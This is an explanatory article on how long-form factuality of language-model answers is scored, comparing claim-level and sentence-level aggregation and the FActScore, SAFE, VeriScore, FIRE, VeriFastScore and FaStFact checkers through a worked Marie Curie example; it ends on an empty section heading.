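# Claim-level and sentence-level factuality verdicts: how aggregation rules change the scores of long AI-written answers

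## What is being judged when a long answer gets a factuality score?

A factuality score measures how much of a text agrees with a trusted body of evidence. Researchers use these scores to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose fluent answers sometimes contain false details. Short answers are simple to score. On SimpleQA, a test of brief factual questions, every reply is right, wrong or a refusal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two of the company's smaller models. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never declined. Even people who disagree about which model did better would mostly agree on which answers were wrong.

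A long answer can be right in some parts and wrong in others. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had human annotators break biographies written by three commercial systems into separate facts. The average ChatGPT biography had about eight sentences and 35 facts, and about 40% of its sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. Calling such a text "false" is defensible but discards most of what a reader would want to know. The paper's opening example compares a biography with two thirds of its facts supported to one with only a tenth supported, and a strict right-or-wrong mark gives both zero.

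The problem already appears in one sentence: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1910." The Nobel Prize organization's fact page, *Marie Curie*, confirms the birthplace, the birth year and the physics prize, but dates the chemistry prize to 1911. (The slip is a plausible one, since 1910 is the year in which Curie produced radium as a pure metal.) Cut into four claims, the sentence comes out like this:

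1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. True.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867. True.
3. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. True.
4. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. False.

Three of the four claims hold, so the sentence scores 0.75 if its score is the share of claims that hold. If one failing claim fails the whole sentence, it scores 0. The text, the evidence and the four verdicts are the same in both cases. Only the aggregation rule, which turns several claim verdicts into one verdict or score, is different. An all-or-nothing rule fails the whole passage if any claim in it fails.

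### From an answer to a score

Researchers call the usual procedure "decompose-then-verify", and Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, still describe it as the dominant approach for long text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the steps. A language model, the decomposer, takes a sentence from the response (the whole answer under test) and returns a set of claims c₁, …, cₙ. A retrieval module searches Wikipedia or the web for snippets of evidence Eᵢ on each claim cᵢ. A verifier, usually another language model, reads cᵢ together with Eᵢ and gives the claim a label yᵢ. The last step aggregates the labels. The fact-checker is the whole chain, and the verifier is one part of it.

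Each step involves choices. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides the work more finely, into eight steps, the last of which repair the text once the errors are known. The first step, decomposition, produces atomic claims, which are short statements each meant to carry one piece of information that a checker can examine alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "atomic" is subjective. For example, a sentence stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and therefore has no king could be one claim or two. ChatGPT and their annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those.

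A decomposer can report every detail of an answer faithfully and still produce more claims than a person would, and the number of claims is the denominator of the score. This is consistent with a check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), in which two of the authors read 410 machine-made claims and found only one that misstated the original answer.

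Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. No one can check "It does not have a king" until "Canada" replaces "it", or search for the second half of the Curie sentence until its subject is restored. In the 410-claim check, 13 claims (3.2%) still depended on their context.

A fact-checker must also decide which statements to check. A verifiable claim is one that evidence could in principle confirm or refute, unlike an opinion or a hypothetical. A fact-checker that extracts every statement, verifiable or not, will penalize a writer for using metaphors. Nearly all of the claims in Wang and colleagues' collection were verifiable (661 of 678), but they had deliberately gathered fact-heavy answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extracted verifiable claims from GPT-4's output on several kinds of task and found 2.31 per sentence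 when the model continued passages from non-fiction books, against 0.03 when it wrote stories.

Evidence search is the weakest of these steps, at least in the older systems. Wang and colleagues' annotators could settle 439 of the 661 claims using the evidence the automatic search returned, but they had to search for evidence themselves for the other 222.

Some newer fact-checkers merge or reorder the steps to save time and money. VeriFastScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) summarizes it, extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one model pass, and FaStFact skips the search step for claims it is already confident about. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse. All three still produce claim verdicts, so the question of how to combine them remains.

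### What the verdicts mean

Song and colleagues use three verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence confirms every part of it and contradicts none. It is contradictory if the evidence refutes at least one part. Otherwise it is inconclusive, either because the evidence doesn't cover some part or because different pieces of evidence conflict. The 1910 claim about Curie is contradictory, since a reliable page gives another year. Min and colleagues give an example of a gap in the evidence. One biography credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to charity, which he may well have made, but his Wikipedia page did not mention any.

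Many fact-checkers merge the contradictory and inconclusive verdicts into a single label, "unsupported". Song and colleagues did so because contradictions were rare. Their annotators judged 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (about 42%). On that evidence, "unsupported" mostly means that the search found nothing decisive, so a score of 45% unsupported does not mean that 45% of the claims are false. "Supported" doesn't necessarily mean true, either. Min and colleagues define it relative to a chosen knowledge source, in their case Wikipedia.

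The definition of "supported" is also all-or-nothing, because every part of a claim must hold. Liu and colleagues object that one wrong year gives the entire claim a zero, even when its core is correct. Claim 4, for example, gets no credit for correctly stating that Curie won the chemistry prize. Counting claim by claim therefore still applies a strict rule, but to a smaller piece of text.

### Claim, sentence, response

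A checker can judge each atomic claim, each sentence as the model wrote it, or the entire response. The larger the unit, the more chances it has to contain an error. In Wang and colleagues' collection of real answers, about 24% of the checkable claims were false (159 of 661), while 56% of the responses (53 of 94) contained at least one false claim. The gap shows the effect of using a larger unit, but these are not typical error rates for ChatGPT, because the team had picked answers likely to be wrong: known hallucinations, plus answers in which an automatic check had supported less than a fifth of the claims.

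Companies publish figures in both units as well. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the documentation of its GPT-5 models, puts them side by side:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

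o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o by claims and slightly worse by responses. The differences are small, and the two columns differ in more than their unit because the response column counts only major errors. Even so, "12.7% wrong" and "22% wrong" both accurately describe the same model on the same kind of traffic.

The sentence is a unit between the single claim and the whole answer, and there are practical reasons to judge at that level. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) study long research reports written by AI agents, each of which can contain hundreds of claims. A single pass-or-fail verdict on a whole report would fail almost every report. They instead judge each sentence as written, partly to avoid the noise of imperfect claim extraction, and any bad part decides the verdict for the whole sentence.

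### Where these units came from

The practice of cutting a text into small content units is older than today's language models. It comes from research on automatic summarization, where researchers wanted to know whether a summary had picked the right content. In the field's main evaluation exercise in the early 2000s, judges compared each summary with a single human-written reference summary and estimated what percentage of the meaning overlapped. People doing this agreed with their own earlier judgments only 82% of the time.

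Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method in 2004, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. Annotators read several human summaries of the same material and mark the content units that recur, each no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that include it. In a set about the Lockerbie bombing, all four summaries reported that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit got a weight of 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so that unit got a weight of 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. A summary containing just those two units would total 7. If two units in the set had a weight of 4, the highest possible total would be 8 and the score would be 7/8. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) still describes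 the method as reliable and objective. The method measures content selection, though, and annotators don't check whether the units are true.

The strict tradition comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which defined a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources". An output meets it if a listener would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the output with its context filled in. Annotators first decided whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, and then whether the source supported all of the information in it. Even a slightly altered detail made an output fail, because Rashkin and colleagues consider the whole output unattributable if any span is. They acknowledge that some uses may need finer measures, and that the choice between judging sentences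 and judging whole utterances depends on the application.

The strict standard makes sense for the outputs it was meant for (chat replies, news summaries, descriptions of tables), because whether a short reply can be traced to its source is a yes-or-no question. It works much less well for ranking models that write 35-fact biographies, as Min and colleagues objected in 2023. They used a unit much like the Pyramid's, dropped the weights so that every fact counts equally, and checked whether Wikipedia supports each fact. Their score, factual precision, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all extracted claims. The Curie sentence fails the 2021 standard and gets 0.75 under the 2023 one.

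### The writer's score and the checker's accuracy

Papers on this subject report two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse. One is a model score, which grades the system that wrote the text. For example, Min and colleagues' human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a factual precision of 58.3%. The other is checker accuracy, the share of a fact-checker's verdicts that match the reference labels people have settled on. Huang and colleagues report 58.5% for FIRE, an automatic fact-checker. Poor checker accuracy is a reason to doubt any model score that checker produces. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) separates the two measures in its software, with one module for evaluating language models and another for grading fact-checkers against human labels.

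Aggregation affects the writer's score and the checker's accuracy differently. Suppose a checker approves all four Curie claims, including the one with the wrong year. It is right about three, so its accuracy on claims is 75%. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it passes a sentence that should fail, so its accuracy on that sentence is zero. Suppose another checker catches the wrong year but mistakenly rejects Warsaw as the birthplace. Its accuracy on claims is also 75%, but it correctly fails the sentence, so its accuracy on that sentence is 100%. The all-or-nothing rule lowers the writer's true score on this sentence from 0.75 to 0, but it can raise or lower the checker's accuracy.

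A checker can also come close to the right model score while misjudging individual facts, if its errors happen to cancel. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, used as a verifier with retrieved evidence, judged individual facts better than a smaller verifier built on the LLaMA model. But it mostly erred by approving unsupported facts, so it scored ChatGPT-written biographies at 65.1%, when the human score was 58.3%. The smaller verifier, combined with a second statistical test, erred in both directions, so its mistakes largely cancelled and it scored the biographies at 58.7%.

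A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of a checker, particularly when most claims are true. On Wang and colleagues' data, a checker that approves everything earns an F1 of 0.88 on true claims and 0 on false ones. (F1 combines the share of claims given a label that deserve it with the share of claims deserving the label that receive it.) The best system they tested reached 0.63 on false claims. *EAVer* reports the quality of claim extraction and labeling separately, along with a false-support rate.

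The reference labels may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers in the material they gave to specialists with PhD-level training. Working alone and within their own fields, the specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. Their accuracy was 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers.

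## How do FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE check a claim, and what do they report?

Researchers usually compare a new fact-checker with some of the same older ones: FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024), VeriScore (2024) and FIRE (2024). The model scores in the original papers are out of date because newer language models have long since overtaken the ones tested, but the procedures are still in use, and each reaches its result differently.

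A two-sentence response helps show the differences. The first sentence is the Curie sentence, which contains four claims, one of which has the wrong date. The second is "Her career was a torch in the dark."

### FActScore: one Wikipedia page and a simple share

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies. A language model (InstructGPT in the original version) splits each sentence of the response into atomic claims, which they call atomic facts. The model sees each sentence without the surrounding text, so a claim may still begin with "she" or "his". This does little harm because the evidence comes only from the Wikipedia page of the person the biography describes. A retrieval program picks five passages from that page, and the verifier receives them with the claim and the question "True or False?" In one variant, the claim must also pass a statistical test, in which another model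 that draws on Wikipedia text hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is. The claim then counts as supported only if it passes both checks.

For a response with a set C of extracted claims, S of them supported, factual precision is

P = S / |C|

where |C| is the number of claims in the set. A model's FActScore is the average of P over all its responses, leaving out those in which it declined to answer.

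The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates all three. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy them fairly well, but not perfectly. When two of Min and colleagues' annotators labeled the same biographies, they agreed on 96% of the claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. Most of the disagreements were about debatable claims, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", given that he had produced a single music video.

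The human annotators gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Besides "supported" and "not supported", they could label a claim "irrelevant" if it was off topic or depended on an earlier false claim. For example, one sentence in a biography said the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, but Wikipedia confirmed only one of them. The annotators marked the claims that she appeared in the other two as not supported, and the claims that those two were television shows as irrelevant. Of the eight claims in the sentence, four were supported, two were not supported and two were irrelevant.

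Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, as the published percentages show. About 65% of PerplexityAI's results were supported, 11% were not supported, 15% were irrelevant, and the rest were refusals. Dividing the supported share by the sum of the supported, unsupported and irrelevant shares gives the reported score of 71.5%. Without the irrelevant claims, the score would be about 85%. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so much of the apparent inaccuracy in its score comes from irrelevant claims.

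The automatic version has only two labels and extracts claims from every sentence. It would count the torch sentence as a fifth claim about Curie, which her Wikipedia page is unlikely to support, and the small response would score 3/5 = 0.60 instead of 0.75.

Min and colleagues report that the automatic score can come within two percentage points of the human score, but no single variant did so for all three models. The LLaMA-based verifier with the statistical test came very close for ChatGPT and was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, but it was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with retrieved passages overrated its own biographies and was off by 5.1 points for InstructGPT and only 0.8 for PerplexityAI. Nobody scoring a new model knows in advance which variant will suit it, and Min and colleagues recommend running both. Both variants still ranked the three models correctly, and their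 scores for 13 sets of biographies (12 by models and one by people) had a correlation of 0.99.

In a sample of 30 errors by the ChatGPT verifier, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages had no direct evidence on the claim. Some claims, such as that an actor appeared in a particular film, can only be settled by reading a whole page. Wikipedia also has gaps. Min and colleagues searched the entire web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three.

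Factual precision does not penalize short answers, so a model can score higher by writing less or declining more often. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in the automatic evaluation, though GPT-4 averaged about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. Two smaller models, Vicuna 7B and Alpaca 7B, both scored around 40%, with 46 and 17 claims. A biography can also be accurate but omit important facts. One about Mary I of England explained her removal from the line of succession in some detail but left out how she was restored to it and became queen. Min and colleagues left recall, the coverage of what a response ought to contain, to future work, but advised reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

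### SAFE: web search and a recall term

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024 to check responses on many topics. It extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, adding only a short task description. The next steps are new. A language model decontextualizes each claim, rewriting it so that it makes sense on its own. Song and colleagues point out that FActScore can skip this step because the relevant Wikipedia page is already known, while SAFE has to search Google. The model then decides whether each claim is relevant to the question and labels those that aren't as irrelevant. For each remaining claim, it repeatedly writes a Google query and reads the results. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, note that SAFE runs a fixed number of searches however easy the claim is. After the last search, the model labels the claim supported or not supported.

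Song and colleagues, who built a competing system, tested the relevance check on 211 claims from five texts. It removed 11% of them, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For a question about the interiors of beautiful castles, it removed the construction dates of a Sicilian castle that the answer had given as an example. The extraction step also produces claims that nobody needs to check, such as "3.2 is a number", and it can draw several overlapping claims from a single statement. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted 39 faults among the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence response. That is only one response, but the faults (redundant, vague and empty claims) are the same kinds that Song and colleagues describe. Every such claim is counted in the denominator, and an empty one is usually easy to support.

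Song and colleagues also object that SAFE was validated only on FActScore's biographies, though it was applied to 38 topics. Good results on biographies are weak evidence of how well SAFE checks answers on philosophy or medicine.

SAFE's most lasting contribution is its score. F1@K combines factual precision with a recall term that rewards a response for containing enough supported claims. K is the number of supported claims at which recall is full:

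R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

If S is 0, the score is 0. The second formula is the harmonic mean of P and R, which is low if either is low.

Without the torch sentence, the small response has four claims, three of them supported, so P = 3/4 = 0.75. With K = 5, R = 3/5 = 0.60 and F1@K = 2 · 0.75 · 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67. If the torch sentence counts as a fifth, unsupported claim, P and F1@K both fall to 0.60.

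As long as a response has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (|C| + K). Adding one unsupported claim to the four-claim response lowers its score from 6/9 to 6/10, while adding a supported one raises it to 8/10. In general, an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. A response that scores 0.67 gains from any claim with better than a one-in-three chance, so a model can raise its expected F1@K by including many doubtful claims. By contrast, leaving out a claim raises expected factual precision whenever that claim is less likely to be supported than the average of the others.

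Once S reaches K, recall is at its maximum and only precision can change the score. A response can then keep adding trivial but true claims without lowering its score, a weakness that Wan and colleagues call the "verbosity blindspot".

### VeriScore: only what someone could check

VeriScore keeps F1@K but extracts only verifiable claims, so it can also score answers full of advice, opinions and comparisons. Song and colleagues' extractor looks for claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The torch sentence yields no claim, and the small response still scores 0.67.

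VeriScore's extractor writes claims from one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the user's question as context. This lets it fill in names and dates as it writes each claim, so VeriScore needs no separate revision step.

VeriScore then searches Google using each claim as the query. The verifier receives up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet (the line or two of text that Google shows under a link), and gives one of the three verdicts. VeriScore reduces these to supported and unsupported before it calculates the score.

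To test the extractor, Song and colleagues showed three annotators 120 texts, each with one list of claims from VeriScore's method and one from SAFE's. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and SAFE's lists did badly even on biographies. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the unverifiable claims. But it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, given how often it removed good claims in the other test.

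All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims that they all labeled. Among the language models, GPT-4o came closest to the human labels, but running the full procedure with it on 400 responses cost more than $1,000. Song and colleagues therefore trained two small open models to imitate the large ones, one to extract claims and one to verify them. The small verifier reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels.

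They set K separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses. It was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of everyday chatbot requests. By this measure, GPT-4o was the best of 16 models in 2024, with an average of 66.5, and the best open model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 58.5. Of two versions of GPT-3.5, the earlier scored 56.0 and the later 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the later version's shorter responses, which averaged about nine sentences instead of sixteen. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the later version was less accurate.

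VeriScore works best on claims that resemble encyclopedia sentences. Claims from explanatory answers are longer, about 12 words compared with 7 in FActScore's biographies, and often assert a connection between two things. One response stated that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, so the claim counted as unsupported. Song and colleagues also searched extensively and found nothing to confirm or refute it.

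### FIRE: search only when unsure

The systems so far collect evidence first and judge afterwards. FIRE, by Xie and colleagues, puts the two steps in a loop. It takes a single atomic claim, and a language model, at first using only what it learned in training, either gives a verdict or writes a search query. If it writes a query, FIRE adds the search results to the evidence and asks the model again. The loop ends when the model is confident enough to give a verdict. If the queries start to repeat or the number of searches reaches a limit, the model has to give a verdict with what it has. The verdict is either true or false.

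For the Curie claims, a model might accept the claims about Warsaw and 1867 from memory and search only for the year of the chemistry prize. SAFE would run its fixed number of searches for each of the four claims.

FIRE verifies claims using a search engine, but it doesn't split a response into claims or combine the verdicts into a score for the response. Xie and colleagues took their claims from existing datasets. The factuality score of a text therefore depends on how FIRE's user extracts the claims and combines the verdicts.

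The main attraction is cost. Xie and colleagues ran FIRE and three other systems on 559 claims. One was FacTool, an earlier checker that uses outside tools such as Google Search. Another was FactCheck-GPT, the system that Wang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark. FactCheck-GPT can start from a document, a sentence or a claim. It splits longer text into sentences and then into atomic claims, rewrites the claims to stand alone, filters out those not worth checking, and turns each remaining claim into several questions for a web search. It labels claims true, false or lacking enough evidence, and it can correct the false ones. With the small model GPT-4o-mini doing the work in every system, the results were:

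| System | Model cost | Search cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | $1.49 | $3.67 | 2.3 hours |
| FactCheck-GPT | $1.28 | no search fee (own web scraper) | 4.1 hours |
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.3 hours |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.3 hours |

In the paper's headline figures, FIRE's language model cost is 7.6 times lower and its search cost 16.5 times lower than the average of its competitors. Compared with SAFE, the most similar system, its language model cost is about 3 times lower and its search cost about 15 times lower.

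FIRE was roughly as accurate as SAFE. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 on false claims was higher than SAFE's on two of the three datasets (0.70 against 0.64, and 0.53 against 0.51) and lower on the third (0.59 against 0.67). The savings depend on how familiar the claims are, though, and a response full of obscure facts would need more searches and cost more. On one dataset, FIRE with GPT-4o identified false claims slightly better when Xie and colleagues turned the search off (F1 of 0.71 against 0.68), so most of those claims must have been common knowledge. On another, turning the search off lowered the F1 from 0.68 to 0.57.

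The true-or-false format also made the test easier. Where a dataset had four labels, Xie and colleagues counted partly supported claims as true and dropped those without enough evidence. VeriScore counts partly supported claims as unsupported, and claims without enough evidence are its largest group of failures. Xie and colleagues attributed 44 of FIRE's 135 errors to the datasets, which contained wrong labels, unclear statements and fragments such as a bare name.

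A later test gives the loop mixed support. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares a FIRE-style agent with a checker that searches once. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, the agent was right on 47.6% of claims and the single-search checker on 38.1%. On ClimateCheck, a set of claims about climate, the agent was slightly worse, with 56.4% against 60.0%. The samples had only 63 and 55 claims, so the ClimateCheck difference amounts to two claims. Accuracy differed more when the same verifier received the correct evidence directly, reaching 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on ClimateCheck. On these harder claims, finding the evidence is a bigger obstacle than deciding when to stop searching.

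### Faster versions: VeriFastScore and FaStFact

VeriScore is slow because it makes many separate model calls and searches. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculated in *VERIFASTSCORE* that an average response of 14 sentences needs 14 model calls to extract its claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to verify the claims, which takes about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore replaces all the model calls with one. Before extracting any claims, it runs a Google search for each sentence of the response and puts all the snippets into a single prompt with the response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then lists the verifiable claims and labels each one supported or unsupported.

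Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on VeriScore's own output. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for averages over whole models. It was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall, and 9.9 times as fast excluding searches. GPT-4o, given a few examples of the same task, reached a correlation of only 0.33.

VeriFastScore agreed less closely with VeriScore on individual claims. It found the same claim and gave it the same label in 66% of cases, gave it a different label in about 18%, and missed the claim in 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with people, so a claim that both systems get wrong counts as a success. VeriFastScore is a reasonable substitute for VeriScore when ranking models, but less so when finding the false claims in a response.

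VeriFastScore also calculates recall differently. VeriScore divides the number of supported claims by K, while VeriFastScore divides the number of all verifiable claims by K, so false claims count toward recall. With K at 5 and the same verdicts, the four Curie claims get a recall of 4/5 = 0.80 under VeriFastScore instead of 0.60 under VeriScore, and an F1@K of 0.77 instead of 0.67.

Wan and colleagues' FaStFact saves time in other ways. Its extractor reads a chunk of many sentences at once, up to the whole response, which makes it less likely to extract the same claim twice. As it extracts each claim, it also gives a provisional verdict from the model's internal knowledge. If that verdict is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability, FaStFact accepts it and skips the search.

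For the remaining claims, FaStFact downloads whole web pages and picks out the passages that best match each claim. The pages average about 7,000 words, compared with about 24 for the usual snippet. Wan and colleagues argue that snippets force verifiers into inconclusive verdicts when the full page contains the answer. That must sometimes be true, but Song and colleagues had earlier checked 15 inconclusive claims by hand, and reading the full pages settled only one of them. For most of the others, further searching didn't help either. The sample is small, but it suggests that many inconclusive claims are too vague or obscure for longer evidence to settle.

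FaStFact's verifier has separate labels for refuted claims, conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence, all of which count as not supported. It labels claims that should not have been extracted "unverifiable" and removes them. On 400 human-annotated responses, its verdicts matched the annotators' exactly for 85.3% of claims, and for 92.9% when the three "not supported" labels were merged. FaStFact used about 5,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per response, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE.

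Wan and colleagues also replace K with K′, the number of claims that human annotators think a checker should extract from that particular response. Recall becomes

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ·|S − K′|))

where γ sets how steep the penalty is. Recall is 1 when S equals K′ and falls off equally on both sides, so padding no longer goes unpunished. But S counts only supported claims and K′ counts all of them. The four Curie claims have S = 3 and K′ = 4, so the wrong date lowers recall as well as precision.

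By this measure, the 400 responses averaged 0.792 in the human annotations, 0.780 with FaStFact, 0.899 with VeriScore and 0.960 with SAFE. FaStFact's average is close to the human one because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It scored the biographies at 0.677, compared with 0.522 in the human annotations, and the responses from HelloBench, a set of long open-ended tasks, at 0.774, compared with 0.889. The annotators also seem to have started from FaStFact's list of claims, since Wan and colleagues report how many claims per response the annotators removed, added, revised and left alone. That would tilt the comparison in FaStFact's favor.

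### Claim verdicts in, no sentence verdicts out

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore extract claims from a response sentence by sentence, then pool the claims to calculate one score for the whole response. They don't give verdicts on individual sentences, and FIRE doesn't receive the sentences at all. FActScore doesn't output sentence-level scores, but Min and colleagues calculated them in a separate analysis. PerplexityAI's score was 50% lower for obscure people than for well-known ones when counted by claims, and 64% lower when counted by sentences.

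To compare older checkers with their own, which judges whole sentences, Huang and colleagues had to add a rule for combining claim verdicts into sentence verdicts. SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and FactCheck-GPT returned verdicts only on atomic claims, and FIRE first needed a separate model to extract the claims. Any sentence-level accuracy for these systems therefore depends partly on a rule that their designers didn't choose.

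| System | Unit extracted | Evidence | Labels | Unverifiable text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims, sentence by sentence | Passages from one Wikipedia page | Supported, not supported (human annotators add irrelevant) | Extracted and counted | Factual precision |
| SAFE | Atomic claims, revised to stand alone | Results of repeated Google searches | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Extracted; the relevance check removes some | F1@K |
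| VeriScore | Verifiable claims, with nearby sentences as context | Up to ten Google snippets per claim | Supported, contradictory, inconclusive; the last two merge into unsupported | Skipped | F1@K, with K as the median claim count |
| FIRE | None; the user supplies claims | The model's memory, then Google results if needed | True, false | Left to the user | One verdict per claim |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic claims, rewritten to stand alone | Web pages found through generated questions | True, false, not enough evidence | A filter removes claims not worth checking | Claim verdicts and corrections |
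| VeriFastScore | Verifiable claims from the whole response | Google snippets for each sentence | Supported, unsupported | Skipped | F1@K, with all verifiable claims counted in recall |
| FaStFact | Verifiable claims, chunk by chunk | The model's memory, then passages from whole web pages | Supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, unverifiable | Skipped, or dropped by the verifier | F1@K′ |

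## How does the way a sentence is split change the score?

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all divide by the number of claims they extract, so the score depends on how finely they cut. The Curie sentence has four claims if the chemistry prize and its year stay together. Another splitter might separate them:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. True.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867. True.
3. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. True.
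4. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. True.
5. Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry came in 1910. False.

When the sentence is split into five claims instead of four, four of the five hold and the score rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If the splitter also returns "Marie Curie was a person", five of six hold and the score is 0.83. With one false claim among n, the score is 1 − 1/n, so splitting the true claims further or adding trivial ones can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. A rule that requires every claim to be true fails the sentence however it is split.

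Splitting can also lower the score. Suppose the splitter returns the three true claims along with both "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1910" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910". The one wrong year now counts as two false claims, so the score is 3/5 = 0.60.

### The same biographies, split seven ways

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much this matters in practice. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, 500 from each of 12 language models, and changed only FActScore's splitting step. Five of their seven methods were prompts for a language model. A sixth also gave the model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The seventh, PredPatt, derived claims from such an analysis by rule and used a language model only to tidy the wording. Five of the seven show the range:

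| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average FActScore | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-ND prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The R-ND prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet the average score was the same. Splitting a sentence more finely raises the score when it separates true details from an error that had made the whole claim false, as in the Curie example. The score stays the same when finer splitting increases the number of true and false claims by the same factor.

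Claims that misstated the original sentence distorted scores more than claims that were merely small. PredPatt turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and a graduate's two degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its claims followed from the sentence they came from, compared with 94% to 98% for the other methods. Its scores were about ten points lower, and it ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4. Rankings could also change between the ordinary prompts. The open model Alpaca 65B scored 3.3 points above InstructGPT with FActScore's prompt but 0.4 points below it with the WiCE prompt.

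R-ND is Wanner and colleagues' own prompt. It borrows from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and a related theory of sentence meaning, and its worked examples split sentences until each claim gives one property of one thing or one relation between two things. The examples seem to matter more than the instructions, since two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced nearly identical claims. Even R-ND left some claims unsplit. GPT-4 had written that Alfred Hitchcock's films "continue to captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers alike", which makes four claims if each verb is paired with each group, but none of the methods returned all four.

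Wanner and colleagues compare splitters by DecompScore, the number of claims per biography that follow from the source sentence. R-ND scored 42.3 and the WiCE prompt 20.0. The score falls when a splitter omits claims, but it also rises with every extra claim that follows from the text, however empty. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields a claim about each state, but also "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". For this reason, they leave atomicity out of their evaluation. The objection seems right, and it means that "as small as possible" can't define the correct number of claims.

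### Trivial and repeated claims

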